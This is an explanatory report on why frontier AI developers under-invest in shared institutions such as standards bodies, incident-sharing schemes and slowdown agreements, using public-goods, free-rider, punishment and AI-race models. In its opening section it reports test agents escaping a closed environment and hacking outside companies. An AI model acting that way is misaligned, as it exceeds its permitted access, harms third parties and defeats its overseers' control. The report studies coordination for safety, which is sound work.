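# Upfront Investment in Coordination Institutions Among AI Developers

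## What coordination institutions are and what they cost before they work

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train general-purpose models that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to an industry non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum, but others, including China's developers, do not.

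A coordination institution is a lasting arrangement through which competitors align their conduct, such as a standards body or a scheme for warning one another about attacks. The upfront investment is the money, staff, information and time that its founders have to supply well before it prevents any harm.

A mistake at one developer can hurt people and firms that had no part in it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on openness, responded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*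 (2026).

Restrictions on one developer can also spread to its rivals. Two Anthropic models went offline for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model because officials found similar capabilities in it, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Officials were responding to capabilities rather than an accident, but an accident could plausibly spread restrictions in the same way. An accident could also make the public lose trust in the whole industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates this danger with the nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident.

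The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to every product built on the same model. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. Competition spreads shortcuts as well. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, so each rival that tests less makes caution more expensive for the rest.

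### Four kinds of institution

Shared technical standards define a common way to do something, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, so that customers, regulators and rivals can compare results. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with competitors on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

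Joint testing or research bodies pool money, computing power or people for work that several developers need. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for instance, collaborate on an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. In the legal study *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint testing also catches dangerous behaviour that a developer's own team misses.

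Incident-sharing schemes let companies tell each other about accidents, near misses, security flaws and attacks. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company must typically notify a public authority when a defined event occurs.

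Arrangements to verify a commitment or coordinate a slowdown let each company check that the others are keeping an agreement, such as a promise to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold. One proposal for such arrangements is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. It says the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asks the US government to support international work on them. The signatories' employers differ on who should lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June it would help build systems for a credible slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

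A single body may do several of these jobs. The planned standards authority would reportedly standardise tests, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

A joint promise is much easier to produce than any of the four because it needs no secure channel, laboratory or agreed test. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for responsible development about two months after talks began, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Forum's information-sharing agreement took ten times as long.

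### What members give up, and what they get later

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build channels for sharing information. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' technical experts and lawyers then spent about a year defining what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Members signed the agreement 20 months after the launch. Eleven months later, in February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, and had used them to improve their models.

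Companies got some benefit before the agreement was finished, because the Forum had already passed a few warnings between them. However, the evidence of benefit comes from the Forum itself, and Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

The lead time is the delay between deciding to build an institution and having it work. The table lists six upfront investments and the benefit of each. Only information sharing has a dated record, so the other timings are rough estimates based on what each arrangement requires.

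| What members give up | What it buys | When the benefit arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Research and tests that no member would pay for alone | A year or more, once results change how companies build or check models |
| Time of scarce experts | Common methods and working contacts at rival companies | Months for contacts, a year or more for a usable standard |
| Secrets | Warnings of flaws and attacks that a rival found first | Soon after each warning, once a channel exists; the Forum's took 20 months to agree |
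| Earlier release dates | Fewer accidents, and a minimum of testing that rivals cannot undercut | When most competitors apply the same tests |
| Legal safety | A settled understanding of what competitors may discuss and agree | When regulators or legislators give guidance, at no fixed date |
| Freedom to act alone | Assurance that rivals will also hold back | Perhaps years later, in an emergency |

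Cash is probably the easiest of the six to give up. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in just under three years, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). By comparison, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Computing power is harder to give up, because a chip running a shared safety test is not training or serving a product at the same time.

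Skilled people are even scarcer. Felstead cites a 2025 press report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million, about twenty times the Forum's whole research allocation. The case is extreme, and nothing suggests the job was in safety, but it gives some idea of what companies will pay to keep expertise for themselves. A company that lends an expert to a joint body pays a salary and loses the work that person would have done for it.

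How much disclosure can hurt a company depends on what it discloses. A report of a jailbreak exposes a weakness in a product. A report that a model has become good at cyberattacks also reveals to competitors how far the model has advanced. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues add in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures involve advancing capabilities, so sharing them may help a rival catch up. The Forum tried to limit this harm with a narrow agreement. It covers three categories of information (flaws, threats and capabilities of concern), and recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. These limits make membership less risky but also restrict what members can do with the information.

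Delaying a release hurts a company most when few of its competitors have agreed to delay theirs. In 2019, OpenAI imagined a developer that releases an image-recognition model it knows it has not tested adequately, because it fears a competitor will reach the market first. A common test would remove the reason to rush, but only once the competitor had adopted it too. Until then, a careful company that waits can lose ground to its rival and also earns its revenue later. If every competitor waits equally long, none loses ground, though all of them still earn their revenue later.

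Legal exposure comes partly from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Felstead argues that fear of a case can deter cooperation even when the fear has little basis. Membership can also create new duties. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies would rationally limit what they shared if joining a sharing scheme exposed them to compulsory reporting to regulators.

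Loss of freedom may turn out to be the most serious drawback, because a company cannot know in advance when the rule will bind. A company gives up little when it signs a pledge to pause at a danger threshold, but it could give up a great deal if its own model crosses the threshold first, when it is probably ahead of the field. Bengio and colleagues list comparable drawbacks for agreements between countries, including long negotiations and less room to experiment with different rules.

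Most of the benefits are prevented accidents, which managers easily undervalue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, reviews research on why people and firms prepare too little for rare disasters. Some treat very small probabilities as zero, and others accept the average risk but believe their own is lower. Older firms in mature industries that have already seen a catastrophe tend to manage such risks better. Frontier AI is a young industry, so its managers have had less chance to learn from such experience.

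If AI developers wait for a disaster to motivate them, the lead time will begin only then. The Frontier Model Forum expects institutions to be hard to revise if a major incident forces decisions under pressure. Meserole told Congress that extending existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole runs one of those channels and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the Forum needed 20 months for its own agreement, which supports the claim about speed.

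### Public goods, club goods and free riders

Suppose the residents of a street consider paying for a neighbourhood watch. Its patrol would deter burglars from every house, including those that didn't pay, and protecting one house would leave no less protection for the others. Economists call a benefit with these two properties a public good. The watch would also text its subscribers about recent break-ins. These alerts are a club good, because an extra reader leaves no less for the others, but the organisers can exclude people who don't pay.

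A household that enjoys the quieter street without paying is a free rider. If every household waits for its neighbours to pay, the patrol never starts, even though each would rather pay its share than have no patrol. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each member leave the group worse off.

Threat reports among AI developers closely resemble the watch. They are a club good because only members of the Forum receive them. When a member uses one to close a gap through which someone might have obtained help with a biological weapon, people everywhere are safer, and so are rival companies that never joined. The Forum therefore supplies both a club good and a public good. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to provide too little AI safety in general, since a company bears the cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit.

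Restricting the reports to members gives companies a reason to join and contribute. It also leaves outsiders exposed to flaws that members already know about, and an accident at one of them could bring new restrictions or public distrust on everyone. The Frontier Model Forum is working to extend its scheme to other frontier companies, which would protect more companies and make membership less exclusive.

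A coordinated slowdown offers far fewer benefits that only members receive. Everyone gains extra time to find and fix problems, including companies that stay out, which may also win customers from those that slow down. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. Even a company that follows the rules may leave others to pay for enforcing them.

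On this reasoning, developers should find it easier to set up information sharing than a slowdown, and so far they have. The Forum's members have shared threat reports since 2025, while the tools for pacing frontier development exist only as a request to governments. Incentives may not be the whole explanation, since checking a rival's training runs is also technically harder than sending it a warning. Even the information-sharing scheme took 20 months to agree on and covers a narrow set of subjects. It is unclear whether short-term incentives prevent the more demanding institutions or only delay and weaken them.

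## Economic theory of who pays to found an institution

A company may decline to help found an institution even if it is sure the institution would work. The benefits may arrive too late to justify the cost, rivals may look willing to pay instead, or the proposed rules may suit someone else better. Long before frontier AI models existed, social scientists analysed these problems in settings such as inshore fisheries, trade unions and electricity supply.

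### Benefits that arrive late

Suppose a joint safety body costs each member 100 now and returns 40 a year to each in years 3 to 7, for a total of 200. Whether this is a good investment depends on the member's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down future benefits. At a rate of 10%, a benefit of 40 one year from now is worth 40 ÷ 1.1 today, or about 36, and each further year of waiting divides it by 1.1 again.

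| Year of the return | Amount | Value today at 10% | Value today at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 24.8 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 40 | 22.6 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 40 | 20.5 | 6.4 |
| Total | 200 | about 125 | about 58 |

A company that discounts at 10% gains by joining, because it pays 100 for benefits worth 125. At 30%, the benefits are worth only 58, so it would lose by joining. The break-even rate is near 15%. If building the institution takes a year longer than planned, so that the benefits arrive in years 4 to 8, the break-even rate drops to about 12.5%.

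Discount rates depend heavily on circumstances. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared villagers who fish near their homes with the operators of large trawlers. The villagers hope their children will fish the same waters, so they care about catches far in the future, while the trawlers can move elsewhere when the fish run out. People discount the future steeply if they may not have enough food for the year, or if they expect others to destroy the resource regardless of their own actions.

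A developer that needs new funding within a year is like the hungry household, since it has to care most about what it can show investors by then. Fear of being overtaken has much the same effect, because a company that expects to fall behind may no longer be in the business by year 7.

Doubt about whether the body will last can more than double a company's effective discount rate. If a company discounts at 10% and also sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the body will collapse, it will behave as if its rate were 22% (1.1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.22), and the returns will be worth about 76 to it. If it sees a further one-in-ten chance each year that it will drop out of the leading group and stop benefiting, its effective rate rises to 36% and the value falls to about 47. Such doubts can also be self-fulfilling, because members who expect a body to fold are unlikely to keep funding it.

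Founders can ease the problem by spreading the cost over several years. If each member paid 20 a year for five years, starting now, the break-even rate would rise from about 15% to about 26%. But a member could stop paying partway through, so instalments help only if the members trust one another to continue.

### Leaving the founding to others

A party that received all the benefits would face only the problem of timing, but when a group shares them, each member also has a reason to let the others pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people acting separately will not adequately advance an interest they share, and that free riding gets worse as the group grows.

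Economists study this temptation with the public goods game, which Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe as follows. Each of G players either puts 1 into a common pot or puts in nothing. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r, which is greater than 1, and divides the result equally among all G players, including those who gave nothing. If N of the other players contribute, the earnings are:

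- for a contributor, r(N + 1)/G − 1
- for a free rider, rN/G

A player who contributes therefore gives up 1 and gets back r/G from its own contribution. If r is less than G, the player loses by contributing, no matter how many others contribute.

Suppose five developers each decide whether to put 100 into a joint body that triples whatever it receives and splits the result equally among all five, whether or not they paid. If all five pay, each ends up 200 better off. If one drops out, it gains 240 and the other four gain only 140 each. If all five reason like the one that dropped out, nobody pays and nobody gains. Real safety benefits are not split this way, but the incentive is the same as long as each company gets back less from its own contribution than it paid in.

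The institution can still be funded if developers share its benefits unequally. Every 100 spent creates 300 of benefit, so a developer that expected to receive more than a third of the benefit would profit from paying even if no one else did. A market leader with a lot to lose from a public backlash might be in this position. But it would pay only as much as served its own interests, so the institution would probably be smaller than the group as a whole would want. Olson's point about group size is also mildly encouraging, because there are few enough frontier developers for them to notice which of them has not paid.

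Some kinds of protection work only once enough members take part. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) models a costly safeguard that needs a quorum of contributors and then shields everyone, including free riders. A developer has a strong reason to contribute if its contribution would complete the quorum, but none if it expects the quorum to fail or to be met without it. Founders can use this incentive by promising to contribute only if a certain number of others do. Ostrom observes that people are often willing to give up immediate returns when they see many others doing so.

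*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the public-goods argument to preparations for AI emergencies. Developers' safety policies focus on preventing accidents and do little to settle how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Robustness, Mengesha's term for the ability to keep functioning after such a failure, benefits almost everyone, but its costs fall on the few who must slow development, narrow deployment or pay for standby capacity.

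Much of the cost comes upfront, because founders have to work out which scenarios to prepare for and which warning signs to trust. They must then keep collecting and analysing data, or the system decays into occasional check-ins that warn nobody and look even less worth funding. Mengesha uses theory and comparisons to nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness to explain why developers would spend too little, but does not measure what they spend or show how large the shortfall is.

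Writing an institution's rules is a public good too, as the political scientist Robert Bates pointed out in 1988, so each company has a reason to leave the drafting and the legal fees to others. Companies therefore have to overcome free riding to found an institution that is supposed to end it.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

Members could penalise those who do not contribute, but someone also has to pay for enforcement. In peer punishment, individuals penalise a free rider afterwards at their own expense, as when one company stops sending warnings to a rival that broke a rule. In pool punishment, members pay into a fund beforehand, as when they hire inspectors. Peer punishers spend nothing on enforcement while everyone complies, whereas pool punishers pay whether or not anyone cheats. Perc and colleagues note that pool punishers therefore always earn less than plain cooperators,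 who contribute to the common good but not to the fund.

These plain cooperators are second-order free riders. Suppose the five developers also need an inspection fund, which costs each of them 20. The table shows one developer's net gain when the other four pay for both the body and the inspections.

| What the fifth developer pays for | No penalties | Penalty of 80 for paying for neither | Also a penalty of 30 for paying for the body only |
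|---|---|---|---|
| Body and inspections | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Body only | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| Neither | 240 | 160 | 160 |

The penalty of 80 makes skipping both payments unprofitable, but the developer still does best by skipping only the inspection fee. If all five developers skip it, there are no inspectors to impose the penalty, and free riding on the body becomes profitable again. The penalty of 30 solves this because it is larger than the fee.

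A penalty also has to be large enough to deter members when they are most tempted to break a rule. In Ostrom's account, a member keeps a rule only if the gain from complying exceeds the gain from breaking it minus the sanction. A farmer who shares an irrigation canal is most tempted in a drought, when stolen water can save a whole crop. A developer might be most tempted when a rival is about to release a stronger model. If nobody inspects, the expected sanction is zero, so promises to comply are not credible and nobody has much reason to propose rules.

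Penalizing second-order free riders raises the question of who will pay to do it. The philosopher Jon Elster concluded that this problem recurs at every level. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, found that a punishment fund can stop this regress because everyone can see in advance who has paid into it. With peer punishment, when everyone cooperates, nobody can tell who would be willing to punish, so the number of willing punishers may fall unnoticed until free riders return.

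In Sigmund and colleagues' model, players tend to copy whoever earns more, and they can opt out of the venture for a fixed income. Without penalties for second-order free riders, pool punishers made up only about one-seventh of the population in the long run, and there was little cooperation. With those penalties, pool punishers took over completely, displacing even peer punishers. Average income fell, however, because the fund cost money even when there was no one to punish.

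Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, reached a similar conclusion with players who interact only with their neighbours on a grid. Under some conditions the fund stayed solvent even when half the players contributed nothing, but it could not stay solvent if even a small fraction were second-order free riders, who paid for the common good but not for enforcement. In one set of simulations, the enforcement fee was 1 and the penalty for skipping it was half the full fine. When the full fine was 1.99, the penalty was just below the fee and the enforcers died out, but when the fine was 2.01, the penalty was just above the fee and the second-order free riders died out instead.

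A joint safety body could apply this result by making inspection fees a condition of membership and withholding its threat reports from companies that do not pay. However, the models fit AI developers imperfectly. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, enforcement emerges only if players can leave the venture and earn an income that does not depend on the others. When participation is compulsory, free riders take over. A developer can refuse to join a safety body, but it cannot escape the regulation or public distrust that follows a rival's accident. Enforcement emerges in Perc's grid model without an exit option, so the lack of one may not prevent it among AI developers.

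Enforcement is hardest to start when few people support it. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, showed that a few enforcers never spread in very large populations, because they would have to punish nearly everyone. In their model, a matching fund solves this problem. Some players contribute to a reward pool, an outside source adds to it, and those who pay for enforcement receive an extra share. The rewards fade once the enforcers have taken over. Rewards can therefore start enforcement, but sustaining it still requires penalties for second-order free riders. A government or foundation could try something similar by matching the fees of a safety body's first members. These members would also be less outnumbered than the enforcers in the model, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

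Legitimacy is a further difficulty, because companies must already regard refusing to fund inspections as wrong before they can penalise another company for it, and they have no obvious reason to do so before the system exists. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, call this a logical conundrum that earlier research had overlooked. Theorists are still looking for the general conditions that resolve second-order free riding, according to *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026).

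### Disagreement over the rules

Companies that are willing to pay may still disagree about what to build. For example, one developer may have designed its tests mainly around cyberattacks and another mainly around biological weapons. Suppose both would gain from a common testing standard. Each would gain 80 from a standard based on its own tests but only 50 from one based on its rival's, because it would then have to rebuild its tests. Without an agreement, neither gains anything.

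Once both companies use the same standard, neither wants to abandon it alone, so their situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Bates discussed such cases as assurance games, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. He argued that cooperation can still fail because the participants prefer different rules and may never agree on one set.

A company can have good reason to hold out for its own standard. At a discount rate of 10%, it would rather wait almost five years for 80 than accept 50 today, if it was sure that its rival would eventually give way. If both companies are equally sure, both wait. At 30%, a company would hold out for less than two years. Impatience therefore makes companies less willing to pay for benefits that arrive slowly, but quicker to settle a disagreement about design. The company whose standard is adopted could also pay the other 15, leaving each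 with 65. To agree on such a payment, they would need to know each other's gains, and neither has much reason to report its own truthfully.

Some companies may prefer to have no precise rule. Mengesha argues that ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, so managers resist rules that state in advance what they will do and when. They also have a more legitimate reason for caution, which is that a badly chosen threshold can do harm. A threshold that is too low causes repeated false alarms, which destroy its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while one that is too high lets damage accumulate before anyone acts.

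### Starting now or waiting

Founders who argue at length about an institution's design risk finishing it too late. Suppose the institution takes two years to build, and the emergency it is meant to handle has a 25% chance of happening each year. If the founders start now, the chance of two years without an emergency is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that the institution will come too late. If they spend a year arguing first, they need three years without an emergency, and the chance of being too late rises to 58%.

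The effect of a delay depends on the yearly risk and the lead time. If the risk is 5% instead of 25%, waiting a year raises the chance of being too late only from about 10% to 14%. At a risk of 25%, founders who could build the body in one year would face a 25% chance of being too late instead of 44%. Cheap groundwork that shortens later construction, such as drafting contracts, may therefore be worthwhile even for companies that want to postpone the main decision.

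Research on power stations gives some support to the case for starting early. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a firm, such as an electric utility, that pays in advance for capacity and cannot reverse the investment. Greater uncertainty about demand led the firm to delay when construction took one year. With an eight-year construction time, uncertainty mattered much less and could even lead the firm to invest slightly earlier, in smaller plants. A firm that waits for clear signs of demand before starting an eight-year project risks a long shortage. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that with a long enough lag, rising uncertainty at first encourages investment and then discourages it.

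These results apply only loosely to AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum worked on its information-sharing agreement for 20 months, which is much closer to the one-year case than to the eight-year case. A utility also pays for its own shortages, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident may fall on other people.

The opposing case is that founders may do better to wait if they cannot recover their investment and will soon know more. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models firms that are unsure about a coming change in tax policy. The firms stop investing until the uncertainty ends, then carry out the projects they postponed. Developers that expect a government to set rules for testing or reporting have a similar reason to delay.

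Early standards can also lock in the wrong rules. Once companies, auditors and regulators have arranged their work around a standard, replacing it means persuading all of them to switch together, which is the same problem that founding it posed. Ostrom expects people who manage a shared resource to make such mistakes, such as building dams that wash out in the first heavy rain or adopting rules that cannot be enforced because no one can check compliance.

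To compare waiting with starting now, suppose, using invented figures, that the body again costs each member 100, the discount rate is 10%, and the yearly chance of an emergency is 25%. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that today's design is useless, and that the founders will find out in a year whether or not they start building. Waiting then saves each member about 27, because it postpones the payment and avoids the risk of paying twice. Starting now helps only if the design works, so it reduces the chance of being too late by four-fifths of 14 percentage points, or about 11 points. If an emergency without the body would cost each member 500, starting now is worth about 56 before discounting, and it beats waiting. If the loss would be 250, the two options are almost equal.

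A company deciding when to help found an institution counts only its own losses. When the public would bear most of the harm, companies may reasonably decide to wait even though an early start would be better for society.

How much founders learn by waiting also depends on what they need to know. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. Scaling up risks irreversibly spreading a dangerous technology, while waiting delays its benefits. Founders of an institution may learn by waiting what new models can do or what legislators will require, but only practice will show whether engineers at rival companies report a security flaw promptly. This practice doesn't carry the same risk as scaling up a technology, because the engineers can do it without building a more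 dangerous model.

A trial could offer some of the advantages of both founding an institution now and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. A pilot costs less than full adoption, lets the firm learn about its own organisation and leaves the main decision for later. Developers could likewise test a joint body on one kind of threat, with a fixed end date. The comparison holds only if members can leave in practice, which could be very hard if customers or regulators adopt the trial standard.

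Mengesha also recommends starting small, with a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios. For each one, developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file how they would respond and what would trigger the response. A minimal version needs only the scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a complete set of plans could create false confidence.

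The case for building an imperfect mechanism sooner rather than a perfect one later is stronger for a registry of plans, which is cheap to start and easy to revise, than for a binding standard. Starting early matters most when institutions have to learn. Regimes for nuclear safety and public health developed over decades of practice, and serious AI failures may unfold too quickly for that. Waiting can still be the better choice when the design is doubtful or the likely loss is modest.

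### What theory alone cannot show

Theory cannot establish which game frontier developers are playing. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they need penalties, which someone has to fund. If it is an assurance game, they may need only confidence that enough others will join. Ostrom quotes the sociologist Pamela Oliver's conclusion that "there is no one 'right' way to model collective action", since different assumptions lead to different results. Models of an AI race add another assumption, a large reward for finishing first.

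The simplest theory also predicts failure too often. It implies that people who share a resource will not write and enforce their own rules, but Ostrom found groups that had done both. Repeated dealings and shared norms had made promises more believable and monitoring easier. The groups she studied were small, however, and many of their members expected to depend on the same fishery or canal for the rest of their lives. AI companies may not expect to compete with the same rivals for even a decade.

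The models leave out much of how an institution is founded. Sigmund and colleagues explain how a punishment fund can spread and survive, but say they do not specify how anyone sets it up. Perc and colleagues write that models show what is possible and experiments show what people do. Theory also cannot supply the numbers its answers depend on, such as a developer's discount rate, its share of the benefits or the yearly chance of an emergency. Two companies that agree on every other fact about a safety body can still make opposite decisions about joining it if one discounts at 10% and the other at 30%.

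## Theory and models of a race between AI developers

In a public goods game, a company that pays for safety loses money, but in a race it may also fall behind a rival that did not pay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could lead every developer to take more risk than it wants. If they all cut safety spending to move faster, they stay in roughly the same positions, but each builds a more dangerous product.

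The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not be true of AI, since latecomers can sometimes learn from the leader and overtake it. Drug companies also value speed but do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make selling unsafe medicines expensive.

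### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too. They suggest strengthening these factors through joint research, openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards or penalties. The last column of the table applies those suggestions to a coordination institution.

| Factor | What it means for a developer | What an institution could do |
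|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects its rivals to be careful | Check their conduct and report on it |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if everyone is careful | Pool research that makes all members' products safer |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it alone is careful | Share the cost of safety work |
| Low advantage | It gains little if it alone cuts corners | Fine or expel members that break the rules |
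| Shared downside | It loses a lot if everyone cuts corners | Publicise evidence of the danger |

An institution probably has least influence over the shared downside, which depends mainly on the technology and on how governments respond to accidents.

Some invented figures show how the factors interact. Suppose a developer values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 5 if both cut corners, 2 if it alone is careful and 12 if it alone cuts corners. It does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so trusting its rival to be careful gives it no reason to be careful too. A penalty of 4 for cutting corners alone lowers the 12 to 8. The developer then does better by being careful if it sees more than a 60% chance that its rival will be careful too. If the institution also shares costs, so that being careful alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the chance only has to be more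 than about 33%.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies should be willing to invest in such mechanisms to the extent that they make the gains from cooperation more likely. In the example, each company is better off by 5 if both take care than if both cut corners. An institution with a 40% chance of moving them from cutting corners to taking care would be worth 2 to each, although each would prefer the other to pay for it.

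The analysis admittedly simplifies a good deal. In practice, companies can take more or less care over safety, may neglect it without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether rivals have kept their word. Modelling a single encounter also makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust in small steps. Very rapid progress in AI would leave less time for that.

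### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models the worry that AI developers will skimp on safety to win a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

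A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

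The table applies the model's formulas to the case μ = 1, where a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

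*Chance of disaster*

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability. When they know every team's capability, the leader sets its safety level at only its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that cannot tell how close the race is do not have this reason to cut precautions to the minimum.

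Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge. They also mention agreements to be safer than competition would allow, but do not model how teams would reach such an agreement or what it would cost. Their result on information implies that a joint safety body could make its members less careful by revealing how closely matched they are. However, teams in the model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to respond to a rival's behaviour.

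### Safe and unsafe play, round by round

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a longer AI race between two companies over many rounds. In each round, a company that follows safety precautions pays a cost c and advances one step, while a company that skips them pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The companies also divide a market benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds.

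With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe companies each get 2 from the market and pay 1 for safety, leaving 1. If only one plays safe, it gets 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while its unsafe rival gets 2.4. Two unsafe companies get 2 each. On the market benefit alone, both would therefore prefer that neither took precautions.

The end of the race changes this, because the first company to finish wins a prize B, or the two split it if they finish together. An unsafe winner also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The next table adds a prize of 10,000, a race that would take safe companies 100 rounds on average, and a 60% chance of disaster for a company that is never safe. Two safe companies each earn 50 a round from the prize. An unsafe company facing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, which is worth 150 a round before allowing for disaster.

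| A company's play and its rival's | Market benefit less safety cost, per round | Average per round with prize and disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 2.4 | 61 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 2 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which by Han and colleagues' formulas arises at this speed advantage when the disaster risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, safe play spreads without help as companies copy whoever earns more. Below it, the two companies are jointly better off taking the risk.

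Han and colleagues also tried a strategy that copies the rival's previous move. This sustains cooperation in many repeated games but made no difference here, whereas penalties and rewards did. In the model, a careful company can penalize an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the careful company somewhat. A careful company can also reward another one by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds up the company it helps. Penalties made companies safer in the dilemma range but, unlike rewards, could also suppress risk-taking where the model counts it as beneficial.

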